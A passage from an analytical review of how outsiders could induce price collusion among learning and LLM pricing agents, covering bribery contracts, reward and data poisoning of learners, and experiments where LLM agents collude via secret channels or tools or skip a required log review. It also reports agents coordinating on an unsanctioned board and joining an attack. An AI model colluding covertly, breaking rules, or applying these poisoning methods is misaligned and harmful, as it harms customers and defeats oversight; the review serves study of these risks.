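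Pricing agents may well be copies of the same software, but joint reasoning wouldn't protect their customers, because sellers profit from a high price, whereas the voters lose if the attack succeeds. Pricing agents that reason jointly therefore have a reason to help the attacker, and also to take its money if they can.

### Bribery contracts

An attacker whom nobody trusts can still make credible promises with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out when someone proves that a condition has been met. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) builds and evaluates three such contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators, who put up a deposit and vote on which version of the ledger is correct.

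Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that a briber could split the ledger by offering bribes of less than 0.09 ether, about $334, although validators have staked about $115 billion in total. Persuading a validator to leave the system would cost about 9.23 ether, or $34,225. The first figure is low because they assume that many validators will take any profitable bribe. Under their own condition, a briber with almost no stake needs validators holding about 53% of the total stake to be willing to do so.

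Karakostas and colleagues examine two defences against bribes that pay validators for their behaviour: confiscating a bribed validator's deposit, or excluding the validator from newly issued coins. Both can make honest behaviour an equilibrium again. But if a successful attack makes the currency's price collapse, these penalties lose value too, and keeping everyone bribed becomes cheaper for the attacker.

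This work shows that bribery contracts are feasible, but not how often anyone uses them. Karakostas and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether bribery has taken place, especially if the money changes hands outside the blockchain. Collusion between shops also differs from a vote on a ledger, where a digital signature proves what a validator did. A contract that pays shops to charge high prices would have to rely on a source of price data, which could be wrong or corrupt.

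### Paying agents that learn

An agent that learns from its rewards may never read a promise, and it responds to a payment only if the payment is included in those rewards. A transfer to the owner's bank account has no effect if it doesn't appear in the agent's profit data. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang and colleagues study an outsider who pays no-regret learners over *T* rounds. The outsider aims to steer them to a chosen Nash equilibrium while the average payment per round falls towards zero.

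Let all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In each round, an agent that plays its part of the target gets a small bonus *α*. It also gets a compensation of 1 if another agent deviates. The compensation makes the target action at least as good as any other, whatever the other agents do. The bonus makes it strictly better. Without the bonus, a no-regret learner could settle on another action that earns the same.

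The best size for *α* is a compromise. Each round in which a learner deviates from the target adds at least *α* to its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best fixed action. For typical algorithms, total regret grows no faster than √*T*. Leaving out constants, the learner can therefore deviate in at most √*T*/*α* rounds, which is a share of 1/(*α*√*T*). The outsider pays *α* in bonuses and also has to compensate the others in those rounds, so its average payment is about

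*α* + 1/(*α*√*T*).

This is smallest when *α* is T^(−1/4). The average payment and the share of rounds away from the target then both fall in proportion to T^(−1/4). Halving the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds, but the total payment keeps growing.

The guarantee is weak over realistic periods. For two learners whose regret is √*T*, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the average payment to each agent after a million rounds is about 0.18, or 18% of the range of payoffs. Sellers that reprice every minute would need almost two years to play that many rounds. In practice, steering may be much faster. Zhang and colleagues also tested a related payment scheme on benchmark games. In most of them, the learners reached the target exactly after a finite number of rounds, with payments capped at 8 or less.

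No fixed total budget is enough to steer all no-regret learners over a long enough period. Suppose two learners have settled on the worse of two equilibria, and the outsider has 100 to spend on moving them to the better one. Zhang and colleagues construct learners that stay at the worse equilibrium whenever it is still an equilibrium of the game with payments. When it isn't, they play actions that make the outsider pay more than 0.5, and later they return to the worse equilibrium. The budget runs out after at most 200 such rounds, which add so little regret that the learners still count as no-regret. For a budget of *B*, the proof allows them to leave the worse equilibrium in at most *B*² + 2*B* rounds, which is 10,200 in this case.

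The result means that an outsider who knows only that the agents are no-regret learners can't be sure that a single campaign of payments will work. It doesn't mean that a limited budget always fails, because these learners are unusually stubborn. If the agents are rational and believe a promise, the outsider can lead them to the same equilibrium without paying anything.

Steering gets harder in games with several moves if the outsider sees only the moves the agents actually make. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, players take turns deciding whether to join a project that pays off only if everyone joins. The project ends as soon as one player chooses a safe alternative, so the outsider never learns what the remaining players would have done. If everyone is playing safe, the outsider has to pay a player to join. But if it pays for every decision to join, it will still be paying after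 the project succeeds. It can avoid this only by paying in a situation that rarely occurs, so each payment has to be very large.

For any fixed limit on the payment per round, there is a game of this kind, with about four times as many players as the limit, in which steering fails. Steering is possible if the limit can grow with the number of rounds *T*, but the guaranteed bound on the average payment falls only as T^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds.

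*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that an outsider can learn the agents' payoffs by adjusting its payments to them. If a seller gains 5 by undercutting, a bonus of 5 for High makes it indifferent, so finding that bonus reveals the gain. The method keeps changing the payments to reduce what the agent earns overall, and the long-run average of these payments reveals the differences between the agent's payoffs. Raising the bonus until the seller switches would be unreliable, because a learner also responds to payments it received long ago.

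### Payments when the agents can retaliate

The steering results with vanishing payments don't apply directly to the pricing game, because High/High is not an equilibrium of a single round. If the sellers are no-regret learners that treat each round separately, the outsider has to pay each of them about 5 per round for as long as it wants both to keep their prices high. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* allows permanent payments and subtracts them from the outsider's benefit, so collusion is worth buying only if the outsider gains more than 10 per round from it.

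Agents that remember each other's prices and care about the future are cheaper to influence, because the threat of a price war replaces part of the bonus. If each agent gets a bonus *b* when both set High, grim trigger can keep both at High as long as the discount factor *δ* is at least (5 − *b*)/10. The outsider therefore needs to offer each seller a bonus of at least 5 − 10*δ*. That is 1 when *δ* is 0.4, and no bonus is needed when *δ* is 0.5 or higher.

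A promise can replace a signal when patient agents are stuck at Low. With a discount factor of 0.9, such an agent gains by moving to High if its rival moves too, and loses only 3 if it moves alone. Suppose the outsider promises 4 to a seller that moves alone on a particular day. Moving is then better for each seller whatever its rival does, so both move and the outsider pays nothing. This is Miller's attack applied to a price rise, and it could cost the outsider at most 4 if it failed. The calculation assumes that both agents will then keep their prices high and punish any later cut, which they wouldn't learn to do from the promise.

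The offer also has to expire. If the outsider repeated it every day, the sellers could take turns setting High alone. One would earn 2 + 4 = 6 and the other 15, an average of 10.5, which is more than the 10 each earns when both set High. The outsider would pay 4 every day, and customers could always buy from the cheaper seller. Monderer and Tennenholtz warned that agents might collude to benefit from an outsider's promises, and that the outsider may have to pay if something goes wrong. Here, that would happen if an agent set Low by mistake or to explore.

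A market where sellers can retaliate is a game with several moves, and the outsider sees only the prices that sellers charge. If neither seller undercuts, the outsider can't see whether the other would have retaliated. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility result for games with several moves concerns learners that play the whole sequence repeatedly, and it relies on specially constructed games. It therefore doesn't rule out steering two pricing agents cheaply, but an outsider can't rely on the guarantee for single-round games either. Two agents that charge High while they receive a bonus may be ready to punish a price cut, or they may only be collecting the money. The outsider can find out which by stopping the payments.

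## What can an attacker achieve by altering the rewards agents learn from?

An attacker who pays bonuses can make High more attractive but can't make Low less attractive, because a bonus can only add to what a seller earns. An attacker who controls the profit figures that the agents learn from can do both. It can report a smaller profit to an agent that undercuts its rival, so it doesn't have to reward agents for staying at High.

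In *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing*, Ma, Wu and Zhu (2021) show how such an attacker could steer no-regret learners. Before each round, the attacker decides what payoffs to report for every combination of actions. The agents then act, and each sees only its own reported payoff. The attacker's cost for the round is the gap between the reported and true payoffs for the combination the agents actually played, so altering the payoffs of combinations that never occur adds nothing to this cost.

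The designer can report the true payoffs when all agents play the target outcome, and change the other payoffs until the target action is dominant. Once the agents have learned to play the target, the designer no longer needs to falsify any payoffs.

### The pricing game with altered profits

Let *u* be an agent's true payoff in the target outcome, and suppose that *m* of the *n* agents choose their target action in some round. Ma and colleagues' rule is to report

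- *u* + (1 − *m*/*n*)*ρ* to an agent that chose its target action, and
- *u* − (*m*/*n*)*ρ* to an agent that didn't.

The number *ρ* sets how strongly the altered game favours the target. To keep the reports plausible, all altered payoffs have to stay within the range of the original ones. Profits in the pricing game run from 2 to 15, and each seller earns 10 when both set High, so *ρ* can be at most 5. With that value, the agents learn from these profits:

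| | B sets High | B sets Low |
|---|---|---|
| A sets High | A sees 10, B sees 10 | A sees 12.5, B sees 7.5 |
| A sets Low | A sees 7.5, B sees 12.5 | A sees 10, B sees 10 |

If B sets High, A observes a reward of 10 for High and 7.5 for Low. If B sets Low, A observes 12.5 for High and 10 for Low. High is better by 2.5 in both cases, so it is now the dominant action.

Lowering the undercutter's profit from 15 to 7.5 would make both sellers setting High an equilibrium, but both setting Low would remain one too, because a seller that switched to High alone would still see a profit of 2 instead of 5. To remove that second equilibrium, the attacker also has to inflate the profit of a seller that sets High alone.

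However, the attacker doesn't need to change the profit when both sellers set Low. Ma and colleagues describe a variant that leaves a payoff alone if it already favours the target enough. Two sellers that both set Low would then see their true profit of 5, and a seller whose rival sets Low would see 7.5 more by setting High.

### Why this costs less than bonuses

An outsider who uses bonuses to keep no-regret learners at High has to pay each seller about 5 in every round, while an attacker who alters rewards has to act only when an agent sets Low. In the version where the rule sets all four outcomes, the attacker has to falsify profits by 18 in total when one seller sets Low (10.5 for one seller and 7.5 for the other) and by 10 when both do.

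Strays become rare because each one adds 2.5 to an agent's regret. If an agent's regret after *T* rounds is √*T*, its regret after a million rounds is 1,000, so it has set Low in at most 400 of them. The two agents together stray in at most 800 rounds, so the attacker falsifies at most 14,400 in profits. Bonuses over the same million rounds would total 10 million.

Ma and colleagues prove this for any agents whose regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than some power of *T* below 1. The expected number of rounds in which the agents stray and the expected total cost then grow no faster than that same power, so the share of rounds with strays and the average cost per round both fall towards zero. The power is one half for EXP3.P, a standard no-regret algorithm that learns only from its own payoffs.

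The two kinds of cost are not quite comparable, because bonuses are money, while the cost of altering rewards measures how much the attacker falsifies. The amount falsified might matter only because larger changes are easier to notice. Ma and colleagues also mention that a designer could change the real payoffs through taxes or subsidies. A marketplace that sets its own fees could do this openly by charging a seller that undercuts a rival and giving the rival a rebate.

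### How fast the learners settle

Ma and colleagues simulated four games with EXP3.P learners and averaged the results over five trials. The table shows how often the agents played the target outcome.

| Game | Target outcome | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both stay silent | 85% | 94% | 98% | 99% |
| Volunteer's dilemma, three players | All volunteer | 60% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
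| Shared pasture, two farmers | Each grazes 10 sheep | 41% | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Rock against paper | 34% | 60% | 76% | 88% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where payoffs differ by at most 4, the average amount the attacker falsified per round fell from 0.71 to 0.03 as the runs got longer. The learners strayed more often than the √*T* calculation suggests, because it leaves out the constants in their regret. But even if the sellers strayed in 2% of rounds, the attacker would falsify rewards by at most 0.36 per round on average, compared with 10 in bonuses.

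Ten thousand rounds take 27 years for sellers that reprice daily and a week for sellers that reprice every minute. The farmers took longer to settle than the prisoners, probably because each had 16 actions instead of two. Without the designer, each farmer would graze 12 sheep.

Rock-paper-scissors was slowest because the target gives one player the best possible payoff and the other the worst. The same problem would arise in the pricing game if an investor in A wanted A to set Low and B to set High, for profits of 15 and 2, because the investor could not report anything better than 15 or worse than 2. Ma and colleagues solve this by starting with a game in which the target is clearly dominant, then gradually moving the target's reported payoffs back to their true values. The target stays dominant, by a margin that shrinks slowly enough for the learners to keep following it. For EXP3.P, the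 number of times the learners stray from the target and the attacker's total cost then grow as T^(3/4). After a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, while √*T* is 1,000.

### Patient agents, and the end of the tampering

Agents that remember each other's prices could exploit a repeated offer of bonuses by taking turns collecting them, but they can't exploit the altered profits this way. In each of the four outcomes, the two reported profits add up to 20, and an agent can guarantee itself 10 by always setting High. Since neither agent will accept less than 10, neither can get more. If the agents are equally patient, the only equilibrium is for both to set High in every round, regardless of any threats they might make.

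The effect can last for a while after the tampering stops. Suppose a learner judges each price by the total it would have earned over all past rounds. After 1,000 rounds of altered profits against a rival at High, High's total leads Low's by 2,500. When the attacker stops, the true profits reduce that lead by 5 per round, so Low needs another 500 rounds to catch up. Learners that give recent rounds more weight would switch back to Low sooner. Patient agents that are ready to punish a price cut may never switch back.

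### When actions change the market

So far, the agents have played the same game every round. In a Markov game, their actions also affect which game they play next. For example, a price war might drive a competitor out of the market, or high prices might attract a new one. Liu and Lai (2023) prove in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that altering rewards alone doesn't always work in Markov games, even for an attacker who knows everything about the game.

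The example has two agents, two steps and rewards between 0 and 1. In each step, both agents choose to cooperate or defect, and the attacker wants both to defect every time. If both defect in the first step, they earn 0.2 each and have a 90% chance of moving to a poor state. If either cooperates, they have a 90% chance of moving to a rich state. If both defect in the second step, each earns 0.1 in the poor state or 0.9 in the rich one.

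An agent that follows the attacker's plan expects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. If it cooperates in the first step and then defects, it expects 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 from the second step alone, so reporting a reward of 0 for the first step isn't enough to deter it. The attacker would have to alter the rewards agents get for obeying, for instance by cutting the 0.9 to below 0.35. But obedient agents still reach the rich state one time in ten, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying rewards throughout the attack.

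The theorem proves that such games exist, but not that they are common. In the same game, the attacker can, with little tampering, get the agents to cooperate in the first step and in the poor state and to defect in the rich one. Liu and Lai give a sufficient condition for an attack to need little tampering. At every step, the reward for the target action must be large enough that the attacker can deduct from it whatever an agent might gain later by choosing another action. This condition is easiest to meet when few steps remain or when all actions earn similar amounts.

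The impossibility result also holds only if the altered average rewards stay within their original range. An attacker who could report an enormous loss for every action it didn't want would always succeed, but Liu and Lai note that such reports would be easy to detect. The attack worked in the pricing game within the range from 2 to 15 because that game has no changing states. In a market where high prices attracted new sellers, the attacker could hide the immediate gain from undercutting, but it would also have to hide the lower profits that later resulted from keeping prices high.

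Liu and Lai avoid the problem by letting the attacker override actions as well as rewards. When an agent chooses any action other than the target, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0. This works without any knowledge of the game, provided that the target action earns a positive reward in every state. In a market, however, overriding actions would mean setting the seller's price, which the outsider considered here cannot do.

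The way an agent generalises from its experience can also protect it. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study a single agent where rewards are linear in a set of features. Suppose the agent treats profit as a straight-line function of price, and the attacker wants it to choose the middle of three prices. No straight line is highest in the middle, so altered profits can't make that price look best to the agent. The attacker could still try to make the highest price look best, because a line can slope upwards.

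Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this idea into a test. An attack can succeed with little tampering if and only if some set of rewards fits the agent's linear model, leaves the target's own rewards unchanged, and makes the target best by a clear margin. They also approximated more complex environments with linear models, and the environments that the test classed as robust were markedly harder to attack. Agents that keep a separate estimate for each price, like those in the pricing game, don't have this protection.

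### Poisoned training data

An agent that finishes learning before a seller deploys it won't react to altered profits, so the attacker would have to tamper with the data it learns from. *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that learn from a fixed record of past play. The attacker changes the rewards in the record before the agents see it, so that the target action is dominant in every state.

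Suppose the record for the pricing game contains each of the four combinations of prices 100 times. To make High as good as Low, the attacker has to close a gap of 5 in the rounds where the rival set High and a gap of 3 where it set Low. This requires changes totaling 800 for each seller, or 1,600 for both, plus a small margin to make High strictly better. The attacker makes these changes only once, whereas bonuses of 10 per round would add up to more after 160 rounds. The attacker also has no particular reason to leave the target outcome's profits unchanged, because agents won't return to that outcome while the attacker is still altering rewards.

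Careful learners allow for the uncertainty in a small sample, so the attacker has to make the lowest plausible reward for the target action higher than the highest plausible reward for any other. Wu and colleagues show that the attacker can find the smallest change to the rewards that achieves this by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. They assume only that the learners will play a clearly dominant action if there is one in the data.

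Because the attack assumes so little, the record has to contain every combination of actions in every state. If any combination is missing, there are learners that the attack can't control. This could be a serious obstacle in a competitive market. If sellers have always set Low, the record contains no examples of High, and an attacker who can change only rewards can't add any.

The total change an attacker must make to the rewards can also grow exponentially with the number of agents. In the worst case, with two prices and *n* sellers, it is proportional to *n* × 2^(*n*−1), so ten sellers require 1,280 times as much change as two. The record grows almost as fast, since it must cover 1,024 combinations of prices instead of four. With many sellers, the attacker's main difficulty may therefore be finding a complete enough record to alter.

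*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that needs less data because it has a weaker goal, which is to make the target a unique Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant one. The attacker has to consider only what each agent would gain by deviating alone, so the record can leave out combinations in which both agents deviate. In a game of matching pennies with 100 records per combination, the average attack cost was about 99, compared with 198 for the attack that makes the target dominant.

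In rock-paper-scissors, the attacker can make rock against rock the only equilibrium by changing two results. The attacker makes each player appear to lose slightly when it plays paper against rock. With a margin of 0.01, each result changes by 1.01, for a total change of 2.02.

This less demanding method applies only to two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In those games, if each player would strictly lose by deviating from a pair of actions, that pair is the only equilibrium. The pricing game isn't zero-sum, so the same approach could leave both players choosing Low as a second equilibrium. Players in a zero-sum game also can't collude for joint profit, so the result is more relevant to misleading rivals than to raising prices. The attacker generally can't fake a unique equilibrium in which the players randomise, because small changes in the rewards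 shift the probabilities.

### What the attacker has to know and control

Ma and colleagues assume that the designer knows the whole game, but their basic rule needs less. It uses the true profit from the target outcome, the number of sellers and a value of *ρ* that keeps the altered profits plausible. The attacker must also see every seller's price in each round to count how many strayed from the target. The variant that changes fewer payoffs requires knowledge of the other profits too. In a market where demand fluctuates, the attacker would have to estimate all of these figures.

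Controlling every agent's feedback is a stronger assumption. If the attacker can alter only the profits A learns from, it may get A to set High, but B still learns from its true profits and earns 15 by setting Low, while A's owner earns 2. This harms one seller and helps its rival, but it isn't collusion, because customers can still buy from B at the low price.

Independent sellers that each calculate profit from their own bank records would be hard to attack. Sellers that rely on the same marketplace or analytics supplier for their sales figures would be more exposed, because one party could alter all their feedback. An insider at such a company, or someone who had broken into it, would be better placed to do this than an outsider who can only publish an index. If agents learn before deployment, an attacker could instead alter a shared simulator or shared training data.

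The guarantee also requires low-regret learners that keep updating as they play, such as EXP3.P. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning agents update too, but they set prices based on past prices and expected future profits, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

### Agents that learn from context

An LLM agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but its behaviour can still change in response to what it reads. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, for example, each agent saw its own profits from up to 100 past rounds. Someone who altered those figures could influence the agent's next price without retraining it.

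Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, study this kind of learning in a simpler model. They train a model with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch on records of states, actions and rewards instead of text. At each step, the model reads its history and chooses an action. With a fixed probability, an attacker replaces the latest reward before it enters that history. The attacker tries to reduce the model's true rewards while limiting how much it changes the recorded ones.

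Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the model against a population of such attackers, which made it more robust than standard algorithms, including some designed for corrupted rewards. Their work shows that false rewards can mislead an agent even when its weights are fixed, if it learns from its context. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could induce collusion, because the attacker faced one agent and didn't try to make it choose a particular action. Lowering an agent's earnings is also an easier goal, since many different mistakes will achieve it.

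LLM agents are not guaranteed to have low regret, and a limited history could keep the attacker's cost per round from fading. Suppose an agent sees only the last 100 rounds. Once its last attempt at Low drops out of the record, it may try Low again, and the attacker has to falsify the result again. If each of two agents does this once every 100 rounds, strays never fall below about 1 to 2% of rounds. The attacker's total cost would then grow in proportion to time, but at up to 0.36 per round it would still be far below the cost of bonuses.

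LLM agents may also notice that something is wrong. Fish and colleagues' agents saw their costs, prices and sales as well as their profits. If an item costs 1 and the agent sells 60 at a price of 1.50, its profit must be 30. Changing only the profit to 15 would make the figures inconsistent, so an attacker would have to alter the sales too. Another clue is that, in the altered pricing game, a seller that charges more than its rival also earns more. A Q-learning agent has no expectations about this, but an LLM was trained on text saying that lower prices attract customers, and it might give that more weight than a few rounds of surprising profits.

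An attacker might, however, need to falsify less to influence an LLM agent than a no-regret learner. Many of the LLM agents in the pricing experiments kept their prices high even with accurate records, so an attacker might only have to falsify the profit from an occasional successful price cut. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Sasnauskas and colleagues tested LLM agents in a market, so it is not yet known how many false profits it would take to move a group of them from Low to High.

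## Has induced collusion been shown in experiments or in markets?

An experiment demonstrating the attack would need agents that serve different owners and exchange no messages. An outsider would try to make them collude by changing only the signals, payments or rewards they receive. The experiment would also have to test the same agents without the outsider, because they might collude anyway.

No published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions in a market. Some simulations of abstract games come close. Ma and colleagues got learners to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by altering their rewards, and Danassis and colleagues' learners used an arbitrary signal to avoid overfishing. But neither game had customers who paid more as a result, and neither involved LLM agents. Nobody seems to have offered competing pricing agents a bonus for charging more, though Soóki-Tóth and colleagues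 built contracts for bribing blockchain validators.

### Advice to competing sellers

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) studied how a company that supplies pricing software could influence the sellers who use it. They paired 966 people as rival sellers of the same item. Each person used a dashboard, modelled on commercial ones, to write rules for a pricing algorithm, such as matching the rival's price after losing a sale. The two algorithms then competed for 50 rounds at prices from 2 to 10, and the seller with the lower price made the sale in each round. Each pair played five games, and sellers could change their rules between games. They couldn't message each other.

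Every price from 2 to 10 can be an equilibrium in this game if both sellers charge it. At 2, each seller earns 1 per round on average, and at 10 each earns 5. The software company therefore only had to get the sellers to choose a more profitable equilibrium, without changing anyone's payoffs. The researchers varied the advice and the ready-made rules on the dashboard, but sellers could still write any rules they liked.

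| What both sellers found on the dashboard | Average price | Algorithms that matched the rival's price (tit-for-tat) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.43 | 8% |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 | 7% |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 | 12% |
| The warning and a chatbot that encouraged cooperation | 4.15 | 7% |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made algorithms | 4.26 | 23% |
| A recommendation to use tit-for-tat and start at 10, with a button that filled in the rules | 5.28 | 40% |

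The neutral chatbot had no significant effect, but all the other versions raised prices. The button raised them by 54%, although most sellers who had it still wrote rules of a different type.

Most of the effect came from the opening price. Once Hillenbrand and colleagues accounted for the lower of the two opening prices in each pair, the differences between the versions were no longer significant. This fits the theory that sellers who could sustain a high price still need a reason to move to it together. The rules mattered too, because a high opening price lasted only if neither algorithm undercut the other aggressively.

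The researchers also replayed algorithms from the first game against those of sellers who had received no help. When only one seller had the button, the average price rose from 3.23 to 3.86. That is about a third of the increase when both sellers had it, though the two-seller figure covers all five games. An outsider who can reach only one seller should therefore expect a much smaller effect.

This experiment has an outside influence and a proper comparison, and the sellers exchanged no messages. But people wrote the algorithms, and the software company advised them in plain language, recommending a strategy and an opening price. An outsider who instead makes a demand index jump can't explain to the sellers what the jump means.

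Hillenbrand and colleagues tested LLMs in place of human sellers, but only on the dashboard without help. When both models in a pair used extended reasoning, they charged 5.20 on average across 15 pairs, about the same as people with the button. A wider mix of models charged 3.55, close to people without help. The obvious next step is to give LLM sellers the same advice. It might have little effect on reasoning models, because their prices are already high.

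Advice can also reduce competition when each seller receives it privately. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025), in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, had 129 people play 25 rounds in markets of three producers, where the price fell as total output rose. In equilibrium, each would produce 24.75 units, but each would earn a third more if all three produced only 16.5. In one condition, an algorithm privately recommended that each producer make 8.25 units less than the most profitable response to the rivals' previous output. The producers, who didn't know about this bias, produced less and earned more than they would have in equilibrium.

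This may be closer to deception than to collusion. The producers could reasonably think the advice was best for them individually. Rebholz and colleagues kept the advice private partly to rule out coordination as a reason to follow it. An AI agent that calculated its own best response might notice that the recommended output was too low.

Recommendations can also fail to keep prices high. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an algorithm recommended a high opening price to human sellers, but prices then fell quickly. Sellers without the algorithm kept their prices closer to their starting level. The two sellers in a market rarely both charged the monopoly price in the early rounds, so the algorithm recommended punishment, and people tended to follow it. A strategy that punishes price cuts can therefore start a price war if some sellers ignore the recommendation to open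 with a high price.

### Changing what the agents earn

A platform can influence sellers' profits by deciding which products customers see. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) simulated Q-learning sellers on a platform with a recommender system, using real-world data to model customers' behaviour. Sellers charged more when the recommender maximised the platform's revenue than when it displayed products at random. Prices were lower when it maximised the benefit to customers. When the recommender combined the two goals, prices rose steadily as it gave more weight to revenue.

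The sellers were independent AI agents that exchanged no messages, and the random display shows what they did without the platform's influence. But the platform was trying to increase its revenue, not to make sellers collude. A recommender that favours high-revenue products could also give a seller a reason to raise its price whatever its rivals did, so part of the increase may not be collusion. The platform also isn't much of an outsider, because it runs the marketplace and controls who makes a sale.

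Xu and colleagues also found that the platform had less influence over prices when it showed each customer more products. Expensive products then kept some exposure even if the recommender favoured cheaper ones. An attacker who could influence only a small part of what customers see would probably have limited influence over prices too.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform and six sellers that learn to exploit an AI agent shopping for customers. The platform chooses how much sellers' bids count in its product ranking, and the sellers choose how much to bid and how aggressively to tailor their product descriptions to the agent. The agent is a formula rather than a live LLM, with biases based on published measurements, such as a preference for products near the top of a list.

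Affonso measured the quality of the chosen product minus its price. This averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked products by quality and the sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions. It fell by 37.1%, to 0.191, when the platform and the sellers both learned through Q-learning. When only the platform learned, it fell by 27.0%. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the better products had higher margins and their sellers could afford more promotion. These two separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, less than half of the loss when both learned.

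Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", but it isn't tacit collusion in the usual sense, because the platform and the sellers don't observe or respond to each other's strategies. Each profits from exploiting the shopping agent whatever the other does, so neither needs a threat of retaliation to keep doing so.

In a part of the study closer to mechanism design, Affonso fixed the platform's ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. When quality counted for at least a third of the ranking, the sellers' learning harmed customers in at most 10 of 100 trials. When the ranking depended only on bids, their learning harmed customers in all 100. A platform could therefore make independent sellers harm customers by changing one rule, but the harm came from worse products winning, not from sellers jointly keeping prices high.

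The best evidence that a reward can start collusion between LLM agents comes from an experiment that didn't involve a market. In Cahyono (2026), *Sticky Collusion*, two agents check pieces of code and then decide whether to accept each other's work. A rule requires them to read the other agent's complete log first, but the logs are too long to send through the channel between them. The agents earn 10 points for each correct verdict, and accepting the work anyway usually earns them those points. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents accept without reading the complete log. Pairs that never received the reward didn't collude.

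Collusion often continued after the reward stopped. Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents from each of three models after they had begun to collude, and told them that the reward had stopped. The pairs kept colluding in 56% of episodes with one model, and in 100% and 97% with the other two. Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every pair. An attacker might therefore need to reward LLM agents only for a while, provided that the agents remember their earlier interactions.

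However, these agents sent each other messages, and the person running the task set the reward. They also broke a rule that they could not follow while doing the task, which is a much smaller step than raising prices for customers.

Cahyono also tried a pricing game and an auction with one of the models, but neither gave a usable test. New agents didn't compete, so it was impossible to tell whether collusion had persisted or the agents were doing what they would have done anyway. An experiment on induced collusion would have the same problem unless it used LLM agents that price competitively until the outsider intervenes, such as the short-sighted agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

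### Secret channels and secret tools

Other experiments give LLM agents a way to collude and measure whether they use it. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in teams of agents that shared a goal, such as assigning software tasks or arranging hospital transfers. It compared teams in which two members had a secret channel with teams that had only a public one. Its main measure was how well the pair did relative to the rest of the team.

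When the pair was not told to collude, its advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models. This is weak evidence on its own, because 11 or more would increase about a third of the time if the channel made no difference and each model's result was equally likely to go up or down. An LLM that rated the conversations for collusion gave clearly higher scores for only two models.

When Nakamura and colleagues instructed the pair to maximise their joint reward, the pair's advantage increased in 15 models. A result at least that high would occur by chance about 1% of the time. Some agents also planned in their messages to collude but didn't act on the plan. The experiment shows that many models will collude when someone tells them to, but in the attack this report describes, the outsider can't give agents instructions or open a channel between them. The agents in the experiment also belonged to one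 team, whereas competing sellers have different owners.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents belonged to one company and coordinated by messaging each other, so the incident provides little evidence about whether an outsider could coordinate competitors' agents without messages between them.

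*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) comes closer to testing a planted signal. Four agents compete in a game, and one of them is offered a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool is either a private channel or a strategic hint. In Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's claims, the hint is that the two partners should not challenge each other. The hint works only if the partner also accepts it.

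The offer stated that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, but ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer did not mention unfairness, Qwen accepted the hint 90% of the time and Claude 49%. An attacker would have no reason to include such a warning, so a model's refusal of openly unfair offers is little protection.

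Accepting the tool didn't always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a hint but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers produced a working alliance. An attack that needs several agents to cooperate can fail if one of them refuses.

Zeng and Rudzicz used four smaller models to test the effects on play. With the private channel, partners in Liar's Bar challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their scores roughly tripled. Rewards also became less equal. On a scale where 1 means that all players earn the same, the final equality score in Liar's Bar was 0.74 without a tool, 0.69 with the hint and 0.60 with the private channel.

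The hint is the part relevant to the attack, because it gives two competing agents the same information without letting them talk. But the agents have already agreed to form an alliance, and the hint contains explicit instructions. A stricter version would give both agents an unexplained signal without asking either to choose a partner. The hint's smaller effect suggests that the lack of communication would matter, at least for these models.

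### RealPage and Amazon

Two US lawsuits allege that companies influenced their customers' or rivals' prices. According to the Justice Department's 2024 complaint against RealPage, competing landlords gave the company private data about rents and leases, and its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. The department later added six large landlords as defendants. *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) describes the alleged system as one that helped landlords align their prices and raised rents for millions of tenants.

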